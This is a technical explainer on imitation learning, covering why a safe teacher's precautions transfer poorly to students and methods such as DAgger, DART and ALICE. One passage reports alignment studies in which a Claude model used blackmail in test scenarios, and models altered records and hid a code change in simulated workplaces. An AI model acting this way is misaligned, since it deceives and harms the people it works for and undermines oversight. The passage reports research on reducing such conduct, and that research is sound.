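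The proof bounds the two constants separately. The unsafe matrix depends on $Q$ through the solution of an equation, and the theorem's assumptions limit how much a small change in $Q$ can change that solution. For the safe matrix, the proof uses tasks that split into independent one-dimensional problems. These have exact solutions, and the derivative of one solution shows how fast the safe matrix changes with the task.

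The fraction in the theorem can be arbitrarily large, but it can also be less than one. With $\lVert B\rVert=0.5$, $\lVert R^{-1}\rVert=1$ and $\alpha=0.9$, it equals $0.243/\lVert A\rVert$, which is about 4.9 when $\lVert A\rVert=0.05$ and about 0.8 when $\lVert A\rVert=0.3$. In the second case, the theorem doesn't show that the safe mapping is more sensitive.

The assumptions are also restrictive. Deviations must shrink quickly without any control, by more than half at every step for the values above. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $D$ must be symmetric and commute with each other and with $R$, which lets the problem split. However, the safe constant was also consistently larger than the other in numerical estimates from 90 runs with random systems that did not have to meet these conditions.

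A Lipschitz constant depends on the most sensitive pair of tasks, so it need not determine the average error on new ones. The researchers therefore trained networks on systems with ten state variables, using 800 tasks for training and 200 for testing. They measured squared error divided by the squared size of the teacher's action. The safe teacher's student had an error of 0.02 per cent on familiar tasks and 40 per cent on unseen ones, compared with 0.01 per cent and 0.3 per cent respectively for the other teacher's student.

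In another version, the students learned the matrix $K(Q)$ directly, as if they had unlimited data on each of 64,000 training tasks. The safe teacher's student had a lower error than the other student on those tasks (0.01 per cent against 0.13 per cent) but a much higher error on unseen tasks (12.7 per cent against 0.14 per cent). The gap therefore can't be due to too few demonstrations within each task. It might still be due to too few tasks, since a symmetric ten-by-ten matrix has 55 independent entries and 64,000 examples cover that space thinly.

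### Quadcopter navigation

The next experiment used a simulated quadcopter that had two seconds to fly from a hover to a target position. Each task was a different target at the same height. The unsafe teacher flew to the target and ignored danger. A risk-avoiding teacher kept out of 25 forbidden cubes, each 0.8 units wide. A risk-handling teacher had trained against an adversary that could push the quadcopter with a force of up to a fifth of its weight.

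All three teachers had practised on the same 40 targets. The students learned from flights to 30 of them, and the other 10 served as unseen tasks. For each training target, the researchers recorded five flights from slightly different starting points and sampled 20 moments from each, which gave 3,000 examples per teacher. A sixth flight to each training target tested fidelity on familiar tasks.

The table gives squared error as a percentage of the squared size of the teacher's action, with standard deviations across repeated runs.

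| Teacher | Training examples | New flights to familiar targets | Flights to unseen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.001 | 0.003 ± 0.001 | 0.25 ± 0.05 |
| Risk-avoiding | 0.001 | 0.006 ± 0.003 | 1.45 ± 0.16 |
| Risk-handling | 0.001 | 0.007 ± 0.003 | 1.94 ± 0.36 |

On unseen targets, the error was about six times as large for students of the risk-avoiding teacher as for students of the unsafe one, and about eight times as large for students of the risk-handling teacher. Errors on the training examples were equal partly because the researchers ran eight random seeds and kept only those in which both the safe and the unsafe students reached the same low training loss. This makes the comparison on unseen targets cleaner, but it leaves out any runs in which one teacher was harder to fit.

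The forbidden cubes stayed in the same places for every task. The student received its own state and the target's position but no list of cubes, so it had to learn from the teacher's flights which detour to take for each target.

All these errors come from states along the teacher's flights. The results don't include the students' own flights, so the experiment shows a loss of fidelity but not how often a student would have entered a cube.

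### A customer-management agent

The last experiment used a language-model agent that creates and updates customer records in a web browser. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the student was a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. The researchers adapted the tasks from *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), a benchmark that checks whether web agents follow policies as well as whether they finish their tasks. Most of the benchmark's rules prescribed an arbitrary order for filling in forms, so the researchers wrote seven new rules.

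Under the new rules, an agent must notify the user before saving personal information or making certain other important changes. It must also warn the user when a new record contains no phone number or email address. The other five rules require a warning before the agent enters a suspicious value, such as an obviously fake email address or a due date before the start date. Only the safe teacher had these rules in its instructions. Neither student received them, so the safe teacher's student could learn them only from the demonstrations.

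The researchers used 30 tasks, such as creating an account with a given name and phone number, and held out six. They made nine versions of each task with different field values. Any field that could be invalid was invalid with probability 0.4. Each student trained on seven versions of each of the 24 training tasks, and the other two versions tested fidelity on familiar tasks. The table shows the percentage of actions that did not match the teacher's exactly, with standard deviations over eight seeds.

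| Teacher | Training examples | New versions of familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1.00 ± 0.25 | 15.77 ± 2.61 | 16.93 ± 2.14 |
| Safe | 1.38 ± 0.54 | 16.48 ± 3.46 | 25.94 ± 4.10 |

On unseen tasks, agreement fell by about one percentage point for the unsafe teacher's student and by more than nine for the safe teacher's student. A developer who tested only new versions of familiar tasks would have found almost no difference between the two students.

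### Agreement on hazardous states

The published results don't show which actions the safe teacher's student got wrong, but the sizes of the two data sets are indirect evidence. For the same 270 task versions, the safe teacher took 2,673 actions and the unsafe teacher 2,349, so following the rules added 324 actions, about 12 per cent of the safe teacher's total. If the safe teacher's student missed all of these on unseen tasks and matched the remaining actions as often as the unsafe teacher's student did, its error would be about 27 per cent, close to the 26 per cent observed. On familiar tasks, the same calculation gives an error of 26 per cent, far above the observed 16.5, so the student had probably learned most of the extra actions there.

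This arithmetic is only suggestive, because the errors could have come from other actions, and a correct warning in different words would have counted as a mismatch. But a student can agree with its teacher 74 per cent of the time overall and still have lost nearly all of the teacher's caution.

When precautions are rarer, their loss is even harder to see. If a share $r$ of states is hazardous, then

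$$\text{overall agreement}=(1-r)\,a_{\text{ordinary}}+r\,a_{\text{hazardous}},$$

where each $a$ is the agreement on that group of states. With $r=0.02$ and 95 per cent agreement on ordinary states, a student that matches the teacher in 90 per cent of hazardous states has an overall agreement of 94.9 per cent. A student that never matches it there has 93.1 per cent. A difference that small could easily pass for variation between training runs.

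Racing experiments in Cao and Borrelli's *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) show a similar imbalance. Their teacher broke the safety limits in 31 of 120 simulated episodes, but in none when a filter replaced each dangerous action with a nearby safe one. A student cloned from the filtered teacher still broke the limits in 24 of 360 episodes on the track it had trained on. In related training runs, the filter corrected the student's action in only 6 to 7.5 per cent of the sampled states, so most of the data had little bearing on when to be cautious.

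An engineer has to identify hazardous states before measuring agreement on them. If the teacher is a program or a language model, the engineer can run it with and without its safety requirements on the same states and select those where its choices differ. With a safety filter, the hazardous states are those where it intervenes. A human teacher can mark the moments when they slowed down or checked something because of a risk.

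The engineer should report agreement on hazardous states separately for familiar and unseen tasks, alongside agreement on ordinary states, because a student that warns the user before every action would do well on the hazardous states but be useless. Kenton and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they added a classifier that blocked actions it classified as dangerous. The classifier reduced catastrophes, but with more than 100 training grids it also made the agent reach the goal less often.

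Random sampling may produce too few hazardous states for a useful estimate. At 80 per cent agreement, a standard error of five percentage points requires 64 independent hazardous states. If 2 per cent of states are hazardous, finding that many means sampling about 3,200 states, so choosing test tasks that contain hazards is more efficient.

Complete runs need a similar breakdown. In the original *ST-WebAgentBench* experiments, agents completed up to 34 per cent of tasks, but fewer than two thirds of those completions complied with the policies. The rate of compliant completion fell from 18.2 to 7.1 per cent as the number of policies per task rose above five.

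### Hazards in the training tasks

The May 2026 study did not compare ways of choosing training tasks, so its implications for data collection are inferences. The most direct is that hazards should vary across training tasks, because varying only the tasks may not teach the student how to adjust its precautions. If the drone's obstacle were always 0.5 metres to the right, flying 0.5 metres to the left would be correct in every training task. The student could learn this as a fixed habit and repeat it when the obstacle was elsewhere.

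The customer-management tasks varied somewhat in this way, since invalid values appeared at random. But several rules applied to only one type of record. For example, only task records have start and due dates, and the 30 tasks covered five record types, so the student probably saw the rule about those dates in just a few training tasks. A better collection would pair each hazard with many different goals and hold out some pairings to test whether the student can apply a familiar precaution in a new task.

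The training set also needs tasks in which the hazard is absent or harmless. Without them, the student can't learn when the precaution is unnecessary. For the drone, the most informative obstacles are near the points where the safe route changes, which are at the centre line and about a metre to either side of it.

Another option is to give the student more information about the hazard. An engineer could add the positions of the cubes to the quadcopter student's input or put the seven rules in the language model's prompt. Neither experiment tested this. The extra information might narrow the gap, but it is unlikely to remove it in every case, because the student in the linear systems had all the relevant information and the gap there was larger than in either of the other experiments.

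Another option is to change the teacher. Earlier results give stronger guarantees for students of smooth and stable teachers, so *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2024) constructs such a teacher by replacing hard limits with a penalty that grows as the system approaches them. The paper addresses smoothness across states, but a safe teacher whose behaviour changed gradually from task to task might also be easier to copy.

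### Whether better data or a stronger student would close the gap

The evidence covers ten unseen quadcopter targets and six unseen customer-management tasks, and the only language-model student was small and had few trainable parameters. Even if safe behaviour is always harder to generalize, a stronger student might learn it well enough for practical use.

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*. They trained a safety component for language-model agents on one tool domain and found that it also worked in eight unseen ones.

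The content of the demonstrations seems to matter a great deal. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied scenarios where a Claude model could pursue its goal by unethical means such as blackmail. They trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined similar opportunities, but its rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the transcripts also included more explicit ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

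A smaller data set of conversations, in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, gave a similar improvement even though it looked quite different from the test. The model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment than models trained on scenarios like those in the test. Anthropic reports a related result, that models trained on identical demonstrations generalized differently when they had received different explanations of the intended values.

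These results suggest that how poorly safe behaviour generalizes depends partly on what the demonstrations contain. They don't directly contradict the May 2026 study, because they concern misconduct instead of agreement with a teacher and come from training a much more capable model. Even after reporting progress on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic found models altering records and hiding a code change when it explored a wider range of simulated workplaces.

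Where a mistake would be serious, an engineer can add a safeguard that operates while the student acts. Kwon and colleagues used a model of each patient's glucose levels to predict the results of the policy's most likely actions and steer it away from dangerous ones. The model adapted its predictions to each new patient using that patient's recent history. The safeguard increased the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13 to 14 per cent for strong algorithms. A safeguard also has to work on unseen tasks, so the engineer needs to test it on them too.

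## Choosing whose actions produce the training states

After choosing the training environments, an engineer still has to choose who acts in them. The engineer can record an undisturbed teacher, let the student act while the teacher supplies the labels, or disturb the teacher so that it has to demonstrate recoveries. The last two take more effort, and how much error they prevent depends largely on how long an episode lasts and whether the teacher could undo a mistake.

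### Why error grows with episode length

Suppose the steering student picks a wrong angle in 1 per cent of the states along the skilled driver's path, and one wrong angle takes the car off the road for good. Over ten steps, which take one second, the car spends an average of about 0.5 steps off the road. Over 100 steps, the average is about 37. The drive is ten times as long but has about 70 times as many steps off the road, because a longer drive gives more chances for a first mistake and leaves more steps after it. If the car could return to its lane after one step, the average over 100 steps would be only about 1.

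Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give general bounds for the two cases. An episode has $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is a policy's expected total cost. The error $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the student's action differs from the teacher's, averaged over the steps. If $\varepsilon$ refers to the states that the *teacher* reaches, as in cloning, then

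$$J(\pi_S)\le J(\pi_T)+T^2\varepsilon.$$

If it refers to the states that the *student* reaches, then

$$J(\pi_S)\le J(\pi_T)+uT\varepsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost when the teacher takes over straight afterwards.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) adds a bound for cloning when the teacher's recordings cover the student's states to some extent. As in the *GUI-Libra* bound, $C$ is the largest ratio of student to teacher state frequencies. An error of $\varepsilon$ on the teacher's states is then at most $C\varepsilon$ on the student's, so the extra cost is at most $TCu\varepsilon$.

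Here are the three bounds for $T=100$, $\varepsilon=0.01$, $u=1$ and $C=5$.

| States on which $\varepsilon$ is measured | Bound on the extra cost | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | $T^2\varepsilon$ | 100 |
| Student's | $uT\varepsilon$ | 1 |
| Teacher's, with the ratio at most $C$ | $TCu\varepsilon$ | 5 |

The first value equals the maximum possible cost of a 100-step episode, so the bound rules nothing out. A student that always gets the first step wrong but matches the teacher in every later state on the teacher's path has an average error of exactly 0.01 on the teacher's states. If the first mistake is irreversible, that student incurs the full cost of 100.

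The second bound comes from comparing a series of drives. In the first, the teacher steers throughout, and in each later one the student steers for one more step before handing over. Two neighbouring drives differ in a single decision, which adds at most $u$ to the cost, and only if student and teacher disagree. Adding up $T$ such differences gives $uT\varepsilon$. The student has done all the steering before each of these disagreements, so the bound depends on its error on states it reached itself.

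Spencer and colleagues print the first bound using the error on the student's states. This appears to be a misprint, since the theorem they cite from Ross and colleagues and their own later theorem about cloning both use the error on the teacher's states. The printed inequality is still true, because $u$ cannot exceed $T$, but it doesn't describe cloning, which controls error only on the teacher's states.

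The comparison of 100 with 1 also uses the same $\varepsilon$ for both bounds, which favours on-policy data. A student usually reaches more varied states than its teacher, and a small network may not fit all of them equally well. If the network's error on the student's states were 5 per cent, the second bound would rise from 1 to 5.

The value of $u$ matters just as much. If the teacher can get back to its usual states within a few steps of any mistake, $u$ is small. But if a single wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, the teacher's labels for states during the fall don't help the policy learn to drive. In that case $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the second bound is no better than the first.

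A student can also have a low average error despite learning the wrong rule. Spencer and colleagues describe a car that must stop at a yellow light and receives its previous action as an input. Suppose the driver holds the throttle for 50 steps and then brakes for 50. A student that always repeats the previous action agrees with the driver in 99 of the 100 recorded states, because the recording supplies the driver's previous action. When the student drives, the input is its own previous action, so it keeps holding the throttle and never brakes.

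### DAgger

DAgger aims to make the error small on the student's own states. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The teacher acts, and a first student trains on the recording.
2. The student acts. The teacher labels each state the student reaches with the action the teacher would have taken there, but the student's action is the one that takes effect.
3. The new states and labels join all the earlier ones in a single data set.
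4. A new student trains on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds. The engineer then keeps whichever student did best in validation, which need not be the last.

Early students make many mistakes that later ones won't, so labelling their states can waste the teacher's time. DAgger therefore lets the teacher make some of the decisions in step 2, with a share that declines each round, for example by halving from 100 per cent to 50, 25 and 12.5. The theory requires the average share over all rounds to approach zero, since even a little help changes which states occur. At a teacher share of 5 per cent, the teacher acts at least once in about 99.4 per cent of 100-step episodes.

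Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. A person supplied the steering labels, and each round added one lap, about 1,000 states. Cloning did not improve as the number of laps grew to 20, because the person's laps were very similar and rarely showed how to recover. After five rounds of DAgger the kart almost never fell, and after 15 it never fell.

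In the second test of DAgger, a planner that could read the internal state of a Super Mario game taught a student that received only features of the image. The cloned student often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings never showed how to get free when stuck against one. DAgger collected those states, and its student learned to get free.

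This test also compared schedules for reducing the teacher's share of the actions. The student travelled an average of 2,980 units per stage, out of roughly 4,200, when the teacher gave up all control after the first round, and 3,030 when the teacher's share halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the first schedule filled the data with images of Mario stuck in one place, whereas under the second, occasional actions by the teacher freed him to reach other states. Learning was slower when the share fell by only a tenth per round, and performance was still rising after 20 rounds.

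DAgger's guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. After roughly $uT$ rounds, at least one student has an extra cost of at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error any single policy could achieve over the states from all $N$ rounds. If the student's design can't fit the teacher's actions in those states, $\varepsilon_N$ stays large however long the procedure runs. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, one with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks generally don't have.

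Averaging over all rounds causes further problems. Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, point out that a car that has to both follow lanes and avoid collisions could do well on this average by following lanes accurately while remaining poor at avoiding collisions. States visited by bad early students can also dominate the average after those states are no longer relevant. DAgger may then fail to settle on a good policy, and in simulations Lee and colleagues observed students that kept changing from round to round without converging.

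### When the teacher is a person

Labelling states is harder for a person than for a planner. If control switches back and forth at every step, a person's corrections can also make the car oscillate.

In a variant called HG-DAgger (for "human-gated"), the person takes over when they decide the student is in trouble, drives until the situation is safe and then hands control back. The labels are better because the person feels the effect of each action. But a long intervention moves the car away from the states the student would have reached, so the data become less on-policy.

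Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, tried to make up for this by adding disturbed copies of each intervention. They estimate how far the student tends to stray from the recorded path, shift recorded states by about that much, and have software generate a short movement back. The actions are joint positions, so a simple controller can connect two nearby states without further help from the teacher.

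They tested the method on a simulated three-jointed arm that had to reach a target through narrow gaps. A path planner stood in for the human and intervened when the arm was about to collide or had stalled. Cloning from 500 demonstrations succeeded in 68.0 per cent of runs. Human-gated collection succeeded in 79.9 per cent after one round and 87.3 per cent after five, and the disturbed copies raised those figures to 82.0 and 89.3. Most of the improvement over cloning therefore came with the interventions, which also added new data.

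In a more realistic simulation of an engine bay, interventions alone did not improve on cloning. The success rate was 57.4 per cent after the first round and 58.1 per cent after the second, compared with 58.0 per cent for cloning. Most failures were collisions within the first second, which left little time to intervene. With disturbed copies, the success rate was 68.8 per cent after the first round and 63.4 per cent after the second, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the standard errors were four to five points.

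### DART: disturbing the teacher

In DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories), only the teacher performs the task during data collection. Software adds random errors to the teacher's commands, so the teacher has to correct for them. The training label is the action the teacher intended, not the disturbed one that was executed. For example, if the software pushes a steering wheel to the left, the student learns the driver's correction to the right, not the swerve.

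The disturbances should resemble the student's own mistakes. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, therefore choose them in stages:

1. The teacher records some demonstrations, with or without initial noise, and a provisional student trains on them.
2. The engineer compares the student's actions with the teacher's on recorded states and calculates the average $\hat\Sigma$ of $(\pi_S(s)-\pi_T(s))(\pi_S(s)-\pi_T(s))^\top$. This matrix describes the size and direction of the student's errors.
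3. The engineer guesses $\alpha$, the total squared error that the finished student will make in an episode, and rescales the matrix to match:

$$\Sigma=\frac{\alpha}{T\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}\,\hat\Sigma.$$

4. The teacher records more demonstrations with Gaussian noise of covariance $\Sigma$. A new student trains on all the data, and the cycle can repeat.

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)$, is the sum of the error variances. If the provisional student's errors have a variance of 4 in steering and 1 in speed, then with $T=100$ and $\alpha=1{,}000$ the disturbances have variances of 8 and 2. The disturbances keep the same proportions as the errors so far but are larger, because a student acting alone will stray further than it does on recorded states.

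Laskey and colleagues tested DART with four people who taught a Toyota robot to push objects aside in a cupboard until it could reach a mustard bottle. Each person gave ten undisturbed demonstrations and then 30 more with each method. Cloned policies succeeded in 49 per cent of trials and DART policies in 79 per cent. The 2017 paper reports this 30-point difference as an average gain of 62 per cent, relative to the cloned policies' success rate. Doubling $\alpha$ reduced success to 72 per cent, possibly because the stronger disturbances made it harder for people to demonstrate well.

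In four simulated walking and running tasks, DART performed about as well as DAgger. For the humanoid, the most complex of the four robots, DART's disturbances reduced the teacher's reward during collection by only 5 per cent, while the students that DAgger put in control earned over 80 per cent less than the teacher. A real robot could therefore fall much less often during collection with DART. Untuned noise that was equal in every direction worked poorly.

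The best noise level also changes during training. In Wang and Kantor's experiments, the best fixed level was 8 to 16 times the arm's typical movement per step in the first round and 2 to 4 times by the fourth. Large disturbances that helped a weak student reduced the success of a stronger one, so the noise needs adjusting after each round.

DART covers states near the teacher's path, which limits what it can teach. Small random errors might never have left Mario pressed against an obstacle, because the planner would have corrected each one before he got there. A student that makes large, systematic mistakes needs the teacher to label the states those mistakes lead to.

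When the teacher is a program, an engineer can get some of DART's benefit without recording new episodes. In *Data augmentation for efficient learning from parametric experts*, Galashov, Merel and Heess (2022) add small random shifts to recorded states and run the teacher on each shifted state to get its action. In simulated humanoid tasks, this took far fewer recorded episodes than cloning to reach a given performance. Reusing the original action for each shifted state works poorly because it teaches the student to ignore differences it should correct.

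These methods make quite different demands on the teacher:

| Method | Who acts during collection | What the teacher has to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Teacher | Perform the task | Few recoveries in the data |
| DAgger | Mostly the student | Label every state without controlling the outcome | Hard for people; the student's failures are real |
| Human-gated DAgger | Student, then teacher | Watch, take over and hand back | Constant attention; some failures come too fast |
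| DART | Teacher, with disturbances | Perform the task while correcting errors | Strong noise spoils demonstrations |
| Shifted states | Nobody | Answer queries about shifted states | Needs a teacher program |

### Using stored demonstrations again

Sometimes the teacher is no longer available but a good simulator is. Spencer and colleagues ask when the simulator is enough, and distinguish three regimes based on whether the teacher is realizable and whether it visits all the states that the student reaches.

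| Regime | Student can reproduce the teacher | Teacher visits the student's states | What is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Cloning with plenty of data |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, with ratio at most $C$ | Stored demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | Labels from the teacher on the student's states |

For the middle regime they propose ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts). The engineer runs the current student in the simulator and estimates how often it visits each kind of state. The next student then trains on the stored demonstrations with the loss

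$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{teacher}}\big[r(s)\,\ell(s)\big],\qquad r(s)=\frac{\text{student's frequency of }s}{\text{teacher's frequency of }s}.$$

If the car is off centre in 1 per cent of the driver's states and 5 per cent of the student's, each off-centre example gets a weight of 5 and each centred one a weight of about 0.96. A student trained with these weights will drift by a different amount, so the engineer has to run it, estimate the weights again and repeat.

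With this loss, the extra cost is at most $Tu(\varepsilon+\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the weighted error and $\gamma$ is the error in the estimated ratio. The factor $C$ no longer appears, but $\varepsilon$ may be larger than before, since the student gives up some accuracy in centred states to improve off centre. Estimating the ratio is also difficult for states as complex as camera images. Spencer and colleagues often raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1 so that a few rare examples don't dominate training.

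Other versions of ALICE compare the states that follow the student's actions with those that followed the teacher's. One of them, taken from an earlier method called FAIL, doesn't need the ratio to be finite. However, the student must be able to return to the teacher's distribution of states in a single step, which is impossible for a driver who has missed a motorway exit, for example.

If every recorded state is centred, the ratio for off-centre states is infinite, so reweighting cannot help. Spencer and colleagues speculate that the middle regime is common in practice, but they don't measure how common.

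The usual benchmarks also could not show an advantage for ALICE, because plain cloning already did well on them. The table shows average rewards over seven random seeds for students cloned from 25 demonstrations.

| Simulated robot | Teacher | Cloned student |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,554 | 3,258 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,487 | 4,605 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 |

Only the Ant student fell far behind, and its results varied widely. Spencer and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks belong to the easy regime. In several cases where earlier papers had reported poor results for cloning, better optimization or a different network produced reasonable results. Some of these tasks also have a narrow range of starting states, which is further evidence that they are easy. A method that beats cloning only slightly on these benchmarks might therefore still be much better on a real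 road.

### When long episodes carry no penalty

The main theoretical challenge to collecting on-policy data comes from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. They prove that cloning can avoid the penalty for long episodes altogether, under these conditions:

- The teacher is realizable.
- Training minimizes the usual log loss.
- The total reward for an episode lies between 0 and some number $R$ that doesn't grow with $T$.
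- The set of policies the student could learn doesn't become more complex as $T$ grows. Using the same parameters at every step usually ensures this.

For a deterministic teacher, one that always takes the same action in the same state, the student's expected loss of reward is then at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the student could learn. With a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.05$, the loss is at most 1.4 per cent of $R$, whether an episode has 100 steps or 10,000.

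The proof counts disagreements by episode instead of by step. Until the student and teacher first disagree, they pass through the same states, so the probability that they disagree at least once in an episode is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. An estimate of this probability from the teacher's recordings therefore also holds when the student acts, with no correction for covariate shift. After a disagreement, the student can lose at most $R$.

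This is consistent with the older bound. An error rate of 1 per cent per *step* allows a mistake in every 100-step episode. If the chance of any mistake is 1 per cent per *episode*, even a mistake with a cost of 100 adds only 1 to the expected cost. Foster and colleagues show that, under their conditions, the number of demonstrations needed to make the per-episode chance small doesn't depend on $T$.

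Relaxing these conditions restores some of the dependence on length. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, $R$ equals $T$ and the bound grows in proportion to $T$, though not $T^2$. If the teacher is also stochastic, keeping the total loss below a fixed amount can take a number of demonstrations that grows with $T^2$. Giving the student separate parameters for each step also adds a factor of $T$, and in that case DAgger can still do better than cloning. Otherwise, as long as the teacher is realizable, no method of querying it on the student's states improves on these results for every set of policies.

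On-policy labels can still help in some cases. Suppose a driver leaves a car park by one of a thousand elaborate routes, all of which lead to the same road. A student trained by cloning has to learn the routes, but one that can ask for help after taking any route only has to learn how to join the road. Foster and colleagues prove, using an example they call somewhat contrived, that such a gap can be arbitrarily large even in two-step episodes.

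The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Each student had the same network design as its teacher, and episode length varied from 50 to 500 steps. As episodes got longer, the reward gap between teacher and student did not grow noticeably for a simulated walker and shrank slightly in an Atari game. It grew mildly in a driving game and more clearly in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer episodes also required a more complex teacher. For the walker, squared error worked about as well as log loss, so the choice of loss function did not explain the result there.

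#### Three ways the conditions fail

The first is a teacher that the student cannot reproduce. Song and colleagues cloned teachers that had information their students lacked, and the error grew strongly with episode length, though less so with DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found little growth in similar tasks with teachers that the student could reproduce, so Song and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between teacher and student, more than a shortage of data, makes errors compound.

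Continuous actions are another difficulty. A student whose steering angle is always wrong by a thousandth of a degree never takes exactly the same action as a deterministic teacher, so the chance of at least one disagreement is 100 per cent. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that the theory of Foster and colleagues is ill-suited to such problems for this reason. The paper draws on a proof that in some continuous systems errors grow exponentially over an episode, whatever the learning procedure. The remedy must then be something other than the learning procedure, such as more exploratory demonstrations.

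The teacher may also make random mistakes that the student should not copy. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a good teacher whose action is replaced by a random one with probability $\eta$ at each step. At $\eta=0.05$, only about 0.6 per cent of 100-step recordings contain no random actions. For episodes of $T$ steps, the number of recordings needed to match the good teacher grows as $(1-\eta)^{-T}$ in the worst case. If the student acts and the noisy teacher only labels its states, the number grows no faster than a power of $T$, because a bad label doesn't change which state the student reaches next.

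In one experiment, a small language model was trained to add 31 numbers step by step. Its teacher had a 20 per cent chance of going wrong at each step and produced only random output after its first error. A student trained by cloning learned nothing useful. Letting the student act was not enough by itself, because standard on-policy training also failed when the student sampled its actions at random. Students that always took their most probable action reached perfect accuracy.

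### A rule for choosing

The engineer should first train a student by behavioral cloning and let it act, in a simulator if possible, then compare how much it disagrees with the teacher on states the teacher visited and on states it reached itself. If disagreement is low on both and success doesn't fall in longer episodes, collecting more demonstrations in new environments is probably a better use of the budget than any of the methods above.

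If disagreement is much higher on the student's states, the engineer can next check coverage by taking a few hundred of those states and looking for similar ones in the recordings. For images, distance in the student's internal representation is a rough measure of similarity, though two images may be close together there even when the right actions differ. The choice of whose actions produce the training states then depends on the teacher and on how serious a failure would be.

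| Access to the teacher | Cost of the student's errors | Coverage of its states | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Low, in a simulator | Poor | DAgger |
| Program | High, no simulator | Poor | Labels for shifted copies of recorded states |
| Person | Low | Poor | Human-gated DAgger |
| Person | High | Poor | DART |
| Recordings only | Low, in a simulator | Good but uneven | ALICE |
| Recordings only | Any | Poor | Find a teacher, or construct corrections |

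Constructing corrections without a teacher is realistic only where a simple rule gives the right action, as it did for the robot arm's joint positions. DAgger is also an option for language-model agents, since a larger model can label the states a smaller one reaches. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) discusses this use of DAgger.

Before collecting labels on the student's states, the engineer should let the teacher take over from a sample of those states. If the teacher usually recovers, $u$ is small and the labels are worth having. If it usually fails, the useful states are earlier in the episode, before the mistake became irreversible. If the teacher recovers by using information that the student doesn't receive, more labels may only add contradictions.

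The methods also work in sequence. For the steering student, the driver could begin with DART on a closed track, where small pushes on the wheel are safe. The pushes should become smaller after each round of training. Once the student stays in its lane there, the driver could let it steer on quiet roads and take over when necessary. These interventions will show which mistakes the pushes never produced.

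## Choosing training states for language-model agents

A language-model agent's state is text, and either the teacher or the student can write it. Suppose a small model is learning from a larger one to fix software bugs by typing commands. At the tenth turn, its state is the bug description, the nine earlier commands and their outputs. The teacher can read this transcript and supply the tenth command, whichever model typed the first nine. This makes labels much easier to get from the teacher model than from a human driver.

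A language-model agent's action is itself a sequence of tokens, usually some reasoning followed by a command, and each token depends on the ones before it. An engineer therefore has to choose which model writes the earlier turns and which model writes the beginning of the current action. Most methods use the same model for both, but the two choices can have quite different effects.

### Who writes the text and how to measure the gap

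In *off-policy distillation* the teacher writes the training text, and in *on-policy distillation* the student writes it. Either way, the student learns to bring its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, express both as one objective:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|y|}D\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n}),\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\big)\right].$$

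Here $x$ is the task, $y$ is the text, $y_{<n}$ is the text before token $n$, and $\rho$ is the model that generates the text. $D$ measures the gap between the student's and teacher's next-token probabilities. Training treats the text as fixed during each update, so on-policy distillation corrects the student's predictions in the states it reached but doesn't directly reward it for reaching better ones.

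$D$ can be forward or reverse KL. Engineers usually use forward KL on teacher-written text and reverse KL on student-written text, so a comparison between the usual off-policy and on-policy methods changes both the text and the divergence. They pair them this way partly for convenience. On student-written text, the average of $\log(\pi_S/\pi_T)$ over the tokens estimates reverse KL, so the teacher only has to score those tokens. On teacher-written text, the average of $\log(\pi_T/\pi_S)$ similarly estimates forward KL. But when both models' full probabilities are available, either divergence can be computed on either text.

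### DAgger for software agents

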